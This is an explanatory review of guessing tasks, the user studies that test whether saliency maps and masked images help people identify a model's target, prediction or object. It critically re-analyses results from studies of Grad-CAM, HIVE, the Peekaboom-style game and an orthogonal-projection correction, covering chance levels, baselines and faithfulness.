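# Guessing tasks as a test of whether visual explanations of AI models are useful to people

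## What a guessing task is and what it is meant to show

A guessing task is a type of user study in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Participants look at a picture that a program has produced to show why a model gave some output. The researchers withhold one fact, such as which object the picture concerns or what the model answered, and participants try to guess it. Their score is accuracy, the share of guesses they get right. If people guess better with one method's pictures than with another's, researchers usually conclude that the first method explains better. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that a high score alone does not establish.

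### Explanation images

An explanation image is any picture that researchers produce to show why a model gave an output. A very common type is the saliency map, a heatmap over an input image that marks the regions said to matter for the output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give a simple example in which an object-recognition network receives a photograph of a cat, the heatmap highlights the ears, and the viewer concludes that the network relies mostly on ears. The procedure that computes such a map is called an attribution method. Studies in 2026 still use Grad-CAM, an attribution method from 2016, for comparison.

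An attribution method computes each saliency map for a target, which can be a class, text prompt, question or answer, so one photograph can yield many maps. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) asked a model that answers questions about images for the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that people can ask different questions about even a single class, such as "Why Husky?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", so a map that suits one question may not suit the other. Guessing tasks rely on this link between target and map, because nobody could tell a method's map for "dog" from its map for "horse" if the two were the same.

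Explanation images take other forms besides heatmaps. A masked image shows only the regions that an explanation marks as important. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns a photograph of a face into a line drawing that stresses the features relevant to the emotion a model detected. Other images represent one unit of the network (a small component, such as one channel of a layer). Researchers can collect the images that most strongly activate the unit, or have an optimisation procedure synthesise one that does so. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) contrasts these "feature visualizations", which concern what a unit is sensitive to in general, with saliency maps, which concern a network's response to an individual input.

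### One trial from start to finish

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. One of their illustrations, a scene with a dog and a horse, can serve as an example of a stimulus, the single item that a participant judges.

A researcher enters the text prompt "dog" for an image of a dog and a horse, and an attribution method computes a heatmap of the regions that contribute to the match between the image and the prompt. The participant sees the heatmap but not the prompt, and reads the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" The options are the dog, the horse and "None of them". The dog is the right answer, and the horse is a distractor, meaning a wrong option. "None of them" would be right if the prompt named something absent from the image, such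 as "sheep". If the heatmap highlights the dog, the participant will probably pick the dog and score a point. If it highlights both animals, the participant has little basis for choosing, and picking the horse scores nothing.

Before confirming the choice, the participant rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then reveal the answer and ask the participant how well the heatmap helps them understand it, again from 1 to 5. Only the guess can be marked right or wrong, since the two ratings are the participant's impressions.

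The full study used 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects. Bilgiç and colleagues computed 1,500 heatmaps, using three prompts per photograph and five attribution methods, each with and without a correction they had devised. Each of 200 participants judged 31 heatmaps, including an easy one to catch people who weren't paying attention. That comes to about four scored guesses per heatmap.

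An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. The chance level is one in three here, and 25% with four equally likely options. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reported about 40% accuracy on a task with four options. That is clearly above chance, but with two options it would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What participants guess

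In the dog-and-horse trial, participants guess which object is the target of a heatmap. They see the map and a list of candidate objects, but not the prompt or class. Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early version with two categories per photograph.

In a second design, participants name the object in a masked image, which shows only the parts of the photograph that the explanation marks as important. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a study in which people saw a heatmap beside the masked image and answered "What is this object?" They could choose one of four classes or "Not sure". The class names included a plain description, as in "Schipperke (Dog)", so that participants did not need to know breeds. The chance level is 25%, but only for people who guess instead of choosing "Not sure". Zhang and colleagues used a similar task with sketches. Their participants saw a sketch of a face for a fraction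 of a second, without the photograph, and picked one of six expressions, for a chance level of 16.7%.

In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, researchers can also hide the question. Participants see the photograph and the heatmap and choose among candidate questions. This seems harder than naming a target, because a heatmap marks a place but doesn't show what was asked about it. Heat over a whole fire hydrant, for example, would fit a question about the hydrant's colour or one about what is standing on the pavement.

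The task is set up differently for individual units of a network. Participants see images that strongly activate a unit, or synthetic images optimised to do so, and have to work out what other images would activate it, without seeing the unit's response to them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants studied five strongly activating images for each of two units, with activation scores printed on the patches. They first described in words what each unit responds to, then simulated its activations. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. The study started with 21 people and covered only two units because even that took 25 minutes on average.

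Finally, people can guess the model's output. In the standard form, forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output. Kim and colleagues show the explanation during the guess, and contrast this with a design in which participants first study example predictions with their explanations, then predict the output for a new image without seeing an explanation. The main task in *HIVE* resembles forward simulation. Participants see one photograph with four of the model's candidate predictions, each with its explanation but without its class name, and pick the correct one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapts that task for a pilot with 33 people and four methods, with three trials per method.

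These designs also differ in which answer they count as correct, which matters only when the model is wrong. If a model labels a husky as a wolf, a researcher could score "husky" as correct because it is true, or "wolf" because it is the model's answer. This choice affects how to read the results of *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), in which 17 participants tried to answer questions about documents from the visual explanations alone. They recovered the true answer at a rate of 0.88 when the model had been right and 0.15 when it had been wrong. The low figure doesn't count against the explanations, because an explanation that led people to the true answer when the model had given a false one would misrepresent the model.

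### Why researchers want a right answer

The usual alternative is to print a few explanation images and let the reader judge. Leavitt and Morcos object that this invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and that a picture can act as a Rorschach test in which researchers see what they already believed. A striking image makes people feel they understand the model, whether or not the image is accurate. They cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled the parameters of trained networks and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many of those maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information about the model. Researchers have since developed methods that aim to be more reliable, but the test shows that a sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence of how a model works.

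Asking people for their opinion improves the sample size more than the kind of evidence. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated on 5-point scales whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether they trusted the classification because of it. These ratings have no correct answer to be checked against. Neither does the preference question that *MorphoSHAP* asks after its guessing task: "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" Opinions can also be badly misleading. Kim and colleagues found that participants considered 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

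Tests of any kind with people appear to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Many of those 128 asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" The percentage is probably too low, because the search identified human studies by words in titles and abstracts. It would miss a paper like that of Bilgiç and colleagues, whose abstract doesn't mention its 200 participants. Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and note that even a tenfold correction would raise the share to only 7%.

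### Three levels of evaluation

Much of this work builds on a framework from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they divided evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. This gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources. Human-grounded evaluation still tests people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can do it and researchers can control its difficulty. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider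 it most appropriate once human studies have validated the class of models in question.

Guessing tasks belong to the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim list forward simulation there, in which people predict a model's output, and cite an earlier task from text analysis in which people had to spot a corrupted item planted in a model's true output. They also list picking the better of two explanations, so the level includes preference studies with no right answer. They say the simplified task should "maintain the essence of the target application". Predicting a model's output meets this condition fairly well, because anyone who relies on a model needs some idea of what it will do. It is harder to argue that guessing the hidden prompt behind a heatmap meets it, because no one's job involves doing that and a user would normally know what they had asked.

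### From a correct guess to a useful explanation

Getting from "people guessed correctly" to "the explanation is useful" takes five separate claims:

1. People scored above the chance level, or higher with one method than with another, by more than luck would produce.
2. They got the information from the explanation and not from something else on the screen or in their heads.
3. The explanation reflects what the model in fact used.
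4. What people took from the picture helps them understand or predict the model in other cases.
5. That understanding improves a decision that somebody actually has to make.

The first is a matter of statistics, but the second can fail for simple reasons. Zhang and colleagues warn that a photograph overlaid with a saliency mask still shows what is in the photograph, which gives it an unfair advantage over a bare heatmap or a sketch. A masked image has the same weakness, because someone who can see a snout can say "dog" whatever the model relied on. To stop participants from answering out of their own knowledge, Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that laypeople cannot tell apart. The direct check is a control condition, in which participants do the same task with no explanation or an uninformative one.

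Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They use an invented example to show that human performance cannot be used to measure faithfulness. In the example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had used.

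In practice, too, a model's explanations can become more plausible without the model relying less on shortcuts, meaning cues that merely happen to accompany the right answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found this in experiments with training methods that steer explanations towards the regions people consider relevant. Forward simulation is arguably somewhat more relevant to faithfulness than the other guessing tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way of turning an explanation into a decision that researchers can compare with the model's own. They count a mismatch as evidence against the explanation, but don't take a match as proof that it is faithful.

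Reading a picture correctly is also different from understanding the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction about their own study. To measure what the picture communicates, they asked participants which expression it conveyed, not what the AI would have predicted. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which saliency maps did not help people predict a question-answering model's answers. They also report that *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found only a weak benefit for predicting a network's output on new images.

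Guessing tasks don't test whether explanations improve real decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged online transactions. None of three popular explanation methods improved their decisions over seeing the model's score alone. In a second experiment, on matching papers to peer reviewers, most participants who saw highlights from such methods believed the highlights helped, but as a group they made statistically worse choices than participants who saw none. Neither experiment used explanation images, and the second used a simplified task, so they don't settle whether heatmaps improve real decisions. They do make it hard to assume that an explanation people find helpful will improve their decisions.

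## Telling which object a heatmap was made for

In the simplest guessing task, people only have to name the object a heatmap was made for. This is a lenient test of an attribution method, because a heatmap can cover the right object and still misrepresent how the model used it. Several popular methods have failed even this test.

### Two objects and one hidden target

Selvaraju and colleagues ran the task in 2016 to test Grad-CAM, which they had just devised. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, whose output is a stack of coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in their networks), each responding to some pattern in the picture. For a given target class, the method works out how much the class score *y* would change if each cell of grid *A*<sub>*k*</sub> rose slightly, and averages this over all the cells of the grid to get a weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub>. It then adds up the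 grids by weight and sets anything negative to zero:

$$w_k = \underset{\text{cells}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

The result is a blurry heatmap that changes with the class. Two older methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, trace the score back to individual pixels and produce what looks like a fine pencil drawing of the photograph, but the drawing for "cat" is nearly identical to the one for "dog". Multiplying the drawing by the heatmap keeps only the lines in the regions the heatmap highlights. When the drawing comes from Guided Backpropagation, Selvaraju and colleagues call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

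For the guessing task they chose photographs with exactly two labelled categories. They recruited 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The study had 90 pairs of a photograph and a target, four kinds of explanation image for each pair, and nine answers per image, which makes 810 answers for each kind. Workers named the target 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with Deconvolution and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. (The paper also gives 61.23% for Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM, while calling Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four, so one of those figures is probably a slip.)

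With Guided Backpropagation, people did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This could be bad luck, because nine people judged each image and presumably tended to agree. The effective number of answers is then closer to 90 than 810, and 40 right out of 90 would not be unusual for guessing. If all 810 answers were independent, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 tries.

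If the shortfall is real, something pushed people towards the wrong object. The images may consistently highlight the object that is not the target, in which case they do carry information, and anyone who reversed every answer would score 55.56%. It seems more likely that the images look the same whatever the target, so people name whichever object stands out. They would then score below 50% if the researchers happened to pick the less conspicuous object slightly more often. Selvaraju and colleagues write in a shorter paper on the same experiment that they made images for one of the two classes in each photograph, so this could have happened. If they had used both classes, a person who gave the same answer for two identical images would have been right exactly once.

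Either way, 44.44% is a poor baseline. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM improved human performance by 16.79 points, but the gain over blind guessing is 11 points. If workers either recognised the target or guessed blindly, 61.23% accuracy means that they recognised it in about 22% of cases. Deconvolution produced only 27 more correct answers than guessing would, so its images may well have been useless to people too. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Guided Backpropagation scored lower than Deconvolution although its images are prettier.

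In a second experiment in the full paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers explanation images from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. Workers favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The Guided Backpropagation images helped people pick the better network even though they gave no information about the target, so a method that fails one guessing task may pass another.

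### A cue whose importance the researchers knew

The Mechanical Turk workers in 2016 had to say what an image depicted. It is more demanding to ask what a model relied on, because then the researchers need to know the answer themselves. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks for which they roughly did. (The first author is not the Kim who led *HIVE*.)

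The researchers gathered photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. They made four versions of this training set, one in which every caption named the right class and three in which random words replaced some or all of the captions. They trained one network on each version and then tested the networks on photographs without captions. The more accurate a network remained, the more it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. All four networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers the result varied from network to network.

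Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then judged saliency maps from two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, attribution methods that assign importance to individual pixels. Each worker did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, and gave a confidence rating.

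The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time. Over 300 tasks, that is about six more right answers than guessing would give, though the 50% chance level is only approximate because a worker could rate both cues equally. When workers saw maps for cabs from the network trained with correct captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. For the network trained with random captions, they saw no difference, although those captions could not have helped it. This may be partly because printed letters have sharp edges, and maps that pick up edges tend to highlight them whatever the network has learned.

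Two other results make the 52% look worse. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led workers to the right cue, the other method's maps did not, and someone with only one set could not have known whether it was leading them to the right one.

The experiment gives weaker support to the alternative that Kim and colleagues proposed, which uses concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that separates examples of some concept, such as stripes, from random images. They use it to compute how sensitive a prediction is to that concept. These scores matched the known answers well, but Kim and colleagues made that comparison themselves and did not ask workers to interpret the scores. They also didn't test Grad-CAM maps, so the result counts against two pixel-level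 methods in 2017 and can't be assumed to hold for all heatmaps.

### Picking the right map out of four

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, reversed the task. Participants saw a photograph of an animal and four saliency maps, one for each of the network's four highest-ranked classes, and had to pick the map for the animal's true class. Most people can recognise a panda, so participants would generally know the class and were matching a map to it. The chance level is 25%.

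The network distinguished 20 kinds of animal with 96.6% accuracy. Each survey had 24 questions and received about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Of the nine attribution methods, Grad-CAM came first with 43.9% correct answers, followed by a contrastive form of Excitation Backprop with 35.8% and the plain pixel gradient with 31.7%. FullGrad (23.7%) and Integrated Gradients (22.2%) came last, both slightly below chance, and the other four scored between 23.7% and 31.7%. Samuel and colleagues do not state how many surveys they ran. If there was only one, each method received about 60 answers, and differences of a few points among the lower-ranked methods are meaningless.

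They suggest that Grad-CAM may have won because of how its heatmaps look rather than how accurate they are. Grad-CAM and Excitation Backprop both highlight broad regions, while most of the other methods produce scattered pixels. A region that covers the animal looks like the right answer, but the network may have told the classes apart by texture, a body part or even the background, and an accurate map of those features could look wrong. People also did better on some animals than on others, regardless of the method. Giant pandas, gorillas and tigers were easy, while humpback whales, polar bears and rhinoceroses were hard, so a study with more pandas and fewer whales would have reported higher scores for the same methods.

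Samuel and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistently each method's maps highlighted the same parts of a bird across different photographs of one species. FullGrad scored highest of the nine methods, with 4.51, and Grad-CAM scored lowest, with 3.22. A method's rank in the guessing task barely predicted its rank in this one, although the rating task used different photographs and had no right answer.

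### When the model is wrong

In the study by Samuel and colleagues, the network was nearly always right, so the map for the true class was usually also the map for the network's first choice. *HIVE* distinguishes between the two maps, because Kim and colleagues ran its four-option "distinction" task separately on photographs the model classified correctly and on photographs it got wrong. In some versions they also asked which of the four classes the model had predicted. Each version had 50 Mechanical Turk workers and a chance level of 25%.

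| Explanation and photographs | Correct class found, model right | Correct class found, model wrong | Model's prediction found, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
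| BagNet, everyday objects | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the photograph, so its heatmaps are part of how it decides. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the photograph with patches from training images, and participants saw those matches instead of heatmaps. Each method had its own interface, so the heatmaps can be compared only roughly with the other two methods.

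Participants' accuracy with Grad-CAM on birds was 71.2%, the highest in the table, but it dropped to 26.4% on the birds that the model got wrong. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 19.8 points, so the average of 50 people is uncertain by nearly 3 points, and 26.4% cannot be distinguished from guessing.

When the model is right, a participant can succeed by picking the map that looks most coherent, because the model's prediction is the correct class. When the model is wrong, its prediction is one of the distractors, and participants could still identify that prediction about half the time, as the last column shows. So the Grad-CAM maps gave them some idea of what the model had predicted but no usable sign that the prediction was wrong.

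People want explanations in large part to help them catch a model's mistakes. A user who ignored the maps and always accepted the model's answer would be right on all of its correct predictions and none of its errors. Someone who chose as these participants did would be right on 71.2% of the correct predictions and 26.4% of the errors, and would do better overall only if the model were wrong more than half the time. Real users would also know the model's answer, which Kim and colleagues withheld, and could combine it with the map. But the maps gave no useful information on the photographs the model got wrong, where users would need help.

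Kim and colleagues saw the same weakness when they showed participants a single prediction with its explanation and asked whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Their accuracy on the incorrect predictions was therefore only 32.8%, far below the 50% chance level, because they tended to accept predictions whether or not they were correct.

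BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most activation, so participants could find its prediction just by choosing the reddest of four maps. They identified the prediction 50.4% of the time for correctly classified birds and 30.0% of the time for incorrectly classified ones. The maps contained the information they needed, but looked too similar for people to use it. A low score in a guessing task can therefore mean that a map is faithful but hard to read.

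Automatic scores of how well a heatmap locates an object are not a substitute for testing the heatmap on people. Kim and colleagues tried three such scores on the Grad-CAM maps: whether the hottest point lies on the labelled object, how much of the heat falls on the object, and how much the hot region overlaps with it. None had a meaningful relationship with participants' choices in the four-option task, and in the yes-or-no task their correlation with participants' confidence was close to zero. Human studies also need not be expensive, as the Grad-CAM version of the four-option task cost $70.

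Telling participants the name of the true class did not help either. On everyday objects, it lowered accuracy with Grad-CAM slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who know the name look for the map that covers the object most neatly, which may be the wrong thing to look for. The drops are small enough to be noise, but the suggestion fits Samuel and colleagues' suspicion about broad blobs.

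When people chose among four options and the model was mostly or always correct, their accuracy with Grad-CAM was 43.9% on animals in one study, and 51.2% on everyday objects and 71.2% on birds in the other. The networks, photographs and participants all differed, so each figure reflects the whole set-up rather than Grad-CAM alone.

### Targets that are not in the picture

Newer models match pictures with free text, so a user can request a heatmap for any word, even for something that isn't in the photograph. Bilgiç and colleagues found that attribution methods often highlight an object anyway. For example, a method may highlight a dog when the prompt is "sheep".

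Their explanation comes from how these models represent text. Each prompt becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that defines a direction, and related words point in partly the same direction. The overlap between two prompts is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Across the names of 1,000 object classes, the average overlap was 0.59, and no pair had an overlap of zero. Many attribution methods are at least roughly linear in the prompt's vector, meaning that if the vector is a sum of two parts, the heatmap is the sum of their heatmaps. Writing *V* for a heatmap and *θ* for the angle, this gives

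$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos(\theta)\, V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where the last term comes from whatever is specific to "sheep". Part of the map for the absent sheep is therefore a fainter copy of the map for the dog. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Bilgiç and colleagues measured the correlation between the overlap of two prompts and the amount of misplaced heat, and got values between 0.18 and 0.35 for the five methods. Overlap thus accounts for something like 3% to 12% of the variation.

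Their correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the shared part before computing the map, without changing the model. It takes a list of other concepts, subtracts from the prompt's vector everything the chosen concepts can account for, and passes what remains to the attribution method.

A study with 200 participants and 50 photographs tested whether heatmaps help people guess the hidden prompt they were made for. Its five attribution methods were Grad-CAM, LeGrad, CheferCAM, AttentionCAM and DAAM. Each photograph had three prompts, two naming objects in the picture and one naming an absent object. When the prompt named the absent object, the right answer was "None of them". The researchers discarded the answers of the 2% of participants who failed the attention check.

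This design makes it hard to score well from the photograph alone. In a study with one map per photograph, a participant could do quite well by ignoring the heatmap and always naming the most prominent object, because that is often the object the researchers chose to explain. Here each photograph appears three times with a different right answer each time, so that strategy is right exactly one time in three. Always answering "None of them" gets the same score.

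Absent targets also expose methods that highlight the same object whatever the prompt. When a task offers two options and both objects are in the image, such a method still scores whenever the object it highlights is the target. If the prompt is "sheep" and the image has a dog but no sheep, highlighting the dog leads people to a wrong answer. "None of them" can be the right answer, unlike "Not sure" in *MorphoSHAP*, which only lets people decline to guess.

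Accuracy was higher with the correction for all five methods, as were the ratings for confidence and for how well the heatmap helped people understand the answer. Bilgiç and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart, without percentages in the text, but their statistical test indicates that the overall improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The study's setup favored the correction. The list of concepts to subtract contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, which were the same three that participants had to tell apart. For the prompt "sheep", the correction could remove what "sheep" shares with "dog" and with "horse", and so erase the patches that would have misled people. The uncorrected methods were not given this information, and a user with a new photograph would have to supply the list.

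The automatic tests used longer, more general lists, and the results were more mixed. With a list of 40 concepts written by a language model, the average overlap between the heat and the object rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for prompts that named the object. For prompts that named something absent, where less overlap is better, it went from 40.1% to 40.3%. With three other kinds of list, the overlap changed by about one percentage point at most. The participants may therefore have seen a considerably better version of the correction than an ordinary user would get.

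Also, a good explanation arguably shouldn't always lead to the answer "None of them." If the model gives "sheep" a fairly high score on a photograph of a dog because both are furry animals with four legs, a map that highlights the dog is faithful. Removing the highlight makes the guess easier but hides the reason for the score. Bilgiç and colleagues tested faithfulness by revealing or blurring pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how the model's score for the original prompt changed. The correction improved the results for three of the four methods they tested and left LeGrad's practically unchanged. This is some evidence that the correction doesn't make maps less faithful, at least for prompts that name something in the picture. For absent objects, the study counts people as right when they report what the photograph contains, even though the model may have been responding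 to something else.

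## Naming an object from the parts an explanation reveals

When people can see a whole photograph, a heatmap may not help them classify it. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which heatmaps made no difference, whether they highlighted relevant or irrelevant regions. Masking the image so that only the parts revealed by the explanation are visible makes people depend on the explanation. If they can still name the object, those parts at least contain information that people can use.

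To make a masked image, researchers use an attribution method to score the pixels or regions of a photograph by importance. They leave the highest-scoring parts visible and cover the rest, often in black. They can show one masked image per explanation, as in the *MorphoSHAP* study, and record whether people name the object. Or they can start with a very small share visible, uncover the next most important parts step by step, and record how early people name it.

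A fair comparison reveals the same area of the photograph for every method. If one heatmap marks 40% of a photograph and another marks 10%, people will probably name more objects from the first simply because they see more. Showing only the highest-ranked 10% of the photograph for each method removes that advantage, but the test then measures only how each method ranks the parts, not how much of the photograph it marks as important.

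### A guessing game with growing images

In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) adapted an online game called Peekaboom, in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method determines what to uncover and a paid worker guesses. The worker first sees 5% of the pixels and chooses among the right label, several random wrong ones and "I don't know". The program uncovers more after each wrong answer or "I don't know", until the worker is right or the whole image is visible.

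About 3,200 workers took part in the study, which used 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. Four attribution methods ranked the pixels of each photograph, and a random order served as the baseline. Ten workers played each combination of photograph and pixel order, for a total of 62,500 rounds of the game.

Lu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of the image uncovered and used the area under that curve as the score. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share uncovered at step *i* and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the accuracy at that step, then

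$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})\,(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

The score is the average accuracy over all shares of the image revealed, from nothing to the whole image. If everyone named the object once 10% of the image was revealed with one method and 20% with another, the scores would differ by only about 0.1. Lu and colleagues also computed the score for an image classifier given images masked in the same way.

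| Order of uncovering | People, food | People, animals | Classifier, food | Classifier, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.619 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.316 | 0.354 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.136 | 0.137 |

People did best with Grad-CAM on both sets of photographs. The lead on food is solid, because the order of the methods stayed the same when Lu and colleagues recalculated the scores from about 90 answers per method instead of 3,000. Like Samuel and colleagues, they suspect that Grad-CAM benefited from highlighting connected regions rather than scattered pixels. The random baseline also scatters its pixels, so some of Grad-CAM's lead over it may not come from choosing the right place. A connected patch in the middle of the photograph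 would have been a tougher baseline.

Guided Backpropagation came second, although people scored below chance with it in the two-object task of 2016. Lu and colleagues used only photographs that showed a single kind of animal, and a method that always picks out the most conspicuous object can do well on those. This version of the task therefore can't detect the fault that the two-object task exposed.

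### How much to uncover

Biessmann and Refiano (2019) looked more closely at the effect of area in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*. They showed 62 Mechanical Turk workers masked photographs of faces and asked whether the expression was happy or angry, with "I don't know" as a third option. Each worker saw 300 images, made by masking ten faces with three attribution methods at ten sizes from 5% to 60% of the pixels.

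Workers were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, less accurate with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for an output back through the network one layer at a time, and least accurate with the plain gradient. The methods differed most when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Above 45%, workers recognised the expression reliably with all three, so a study that had used only the largest share of visible pixels would have found no difference between them.

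At the smallest sizes accuracy was as low as 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two expressions, presumably because "I don't know" counted as incorrect. With 6% of the pixels visible, workers named an expression in only 663 of 1,860 cases. When between 6% and 15% was visible, they were almost twice as willing to answer with Guided Backpropagation as with the plain gradient. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore reflects how willing people were to answer.

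The same readiness to answer may explain why workers tended to repeat the model's mistakes more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano see this as a warning that an intuitive explanation can make people trust a model too much. But with only two expressions to choose from, anyone who answers wrongly on a face the model misread agrees with the model, so people who answer more often have more chances to repeat its mistakes.

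A second paper, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), reports the same experiment with the same 62 people, so it adds no independent support.

### Parts chosen by people and parts chosen by networks

Comparing attribution methods with each other doesn't show how good a selection of parts could be. One way to find out is to let people choose the parts. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, did this with 300 photographs, each divided into 50 segments. (The first author is not the Zhang who led *SketchXplain*.)

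First, 68 workers saw labelled photographs and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, most important first. The researchers merged five workers' choices into one order per photograph. They also ranked the segments for three image classifiers using SHAP, an attribution method based on a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Then 309 other workers saw the segments appear one at a time, in one of the four orders, and typed guesses. Typing a name is harder than picking one from a list, and blind guessing almost never succeeds.

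On easy photographs, people needed an average of 8.7 segments to name the object when the network Inception-ResNet-V2 set the order, and 9.6 with the human-chosen order. They needed more with the other two networks, 10.7 for Inception-V3 and 13.1 for VGG19. On difficult photographs, the averages for Inception-ResNet-V2 and the human-chosen order were nearly equal, at 14.3 and 14.6. Only one of the three networks therefore did better than people, and clearly so only on easy photographs, although Müller and colleagues describe the study as showing that people needed fewer machine-chosen segments than human-chosen ones.

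The averages also leave out the photographs that people never recognised. People eventually recognised 217 of the 300 photographs with the human order and 244 with VGG19's order, which was the slowest of the four. VGG19's average may therefore look worse partly because it includes harder photographs.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues attribute the best network's success to context. For a photograph of women in kimonos, people chose segments of the kimono, while the networks also picked faces and hands, which make the clothing easier to recognise. Context could also mislead. For a boathouse, the networks favoured sky, river and grass, and the segments people chose worked better. The workers who chose the segments didn't know that others would have to guess from them. They might have included more context if they had known, so the experiment doesn't show the best that people can do.

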